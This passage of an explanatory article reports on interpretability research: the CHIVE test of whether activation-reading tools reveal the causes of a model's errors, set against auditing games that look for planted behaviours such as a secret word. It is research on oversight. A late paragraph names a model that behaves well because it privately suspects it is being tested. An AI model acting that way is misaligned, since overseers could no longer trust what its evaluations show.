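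The predictor used the tools, with mixed results. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated this phrase and never mentioned the surrounding context. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the explanation and would give it even without that context. In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel, "xqc", that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from another function's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

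Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because they describe what is present in the activations without showing what causes what. The outputs almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour. But in a sample of 479 true claims, the autoencoder's output stated a causal link between the two for only 3. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

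On this view, planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training adds something that doesn't belong in the conversation. In a model trained to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. But the cause of Gemma's error about randomNum was in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

The researchers have some evidence that predictions could be better than those made from the conversation alone, although the room for improvement may have been small. They trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about the models' own behaviour. On the unfiltered claims, these models beat Opus 4.8, which read only the conversation, by 0.015 and 0.033.

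### How far the null result reaches

CHIVE's test differs from an auditing game in its task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. In AuditBench, the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, while CHIVE's predictor was given the behaviour and a proposed cause and only had to decide whether they were connected. The researchers didn't try this prediction task on models with planted behaviours. If the tools also failed there, the difficulty of reading causes from activations would be a better explanation for CHIVE's result than the lack of an imprint. Without that comparison, CHIVE can't show how much of the tools' success in auditing games comes from narrow training.

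A feature can also give a tester ideas for inputs to try, even if it doesn't reveal causes. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that tools are often needed for this. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the right cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, a tester looking for unknown failures doesn't yet have a behaviour to describe. The researchers accept that tools may be useful for scanning many transcripts or suggesting a fine-tuned model's possible quirk, but they tested neither use.

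The tools were also read-only, which ruled out ablation, patching and steering, the usual ways to find out what a model relies on. Fetterman's sign test, which neutralises a command and measures the effect on the verdict, would also have been ruled out. The restriction makes sense because changing the model's activations can come close to running the edit itself. But it means the result doesn't apply to methods that intervene on the model. The result also doesn't cover gradients, the one kind of internal evidence that reliably helped in Pando when the models' explanations were missing or false.

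The predictor examined an ordinary chat model without the version from before chat training. Someone testing a newly fine-tuned model usually has the base model too. In experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, activation oracles and the logit lens generally did better when they could compare two models. A comparison might help with errors that fine-tuning created, though not with errors that both models share.

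People who favour internal tools can also reply that CHIVE tests these tools where they are least needed. Anyone who can query Gemma can rename the parameters and see how it responds. Internal tools matter most when no clean edit of the prompt would settle the question, for example when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt would often change the task as well.

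Karvonen and colleagues also make this point, and agree that doing well on their test isn't useful in itself. They defend the test as a way to measure how far to trust a tool when nothing else can check its answers. If a tool can't identify the known cause of an error, we have less reason to trust it when the cause is unknown.

That argument is stronger for some questions than for others. An auditor needs an accurate description of a model's activations to learn whether it represents a conversation as a test, and CHIVE's test didn't measure this directly. Learning whether that representation changed the model's behaviour also requires a causal link, which the tools almost never supplied. Anthropic tried to find that link with steering experiments in the Claude Mythos Preview audit.
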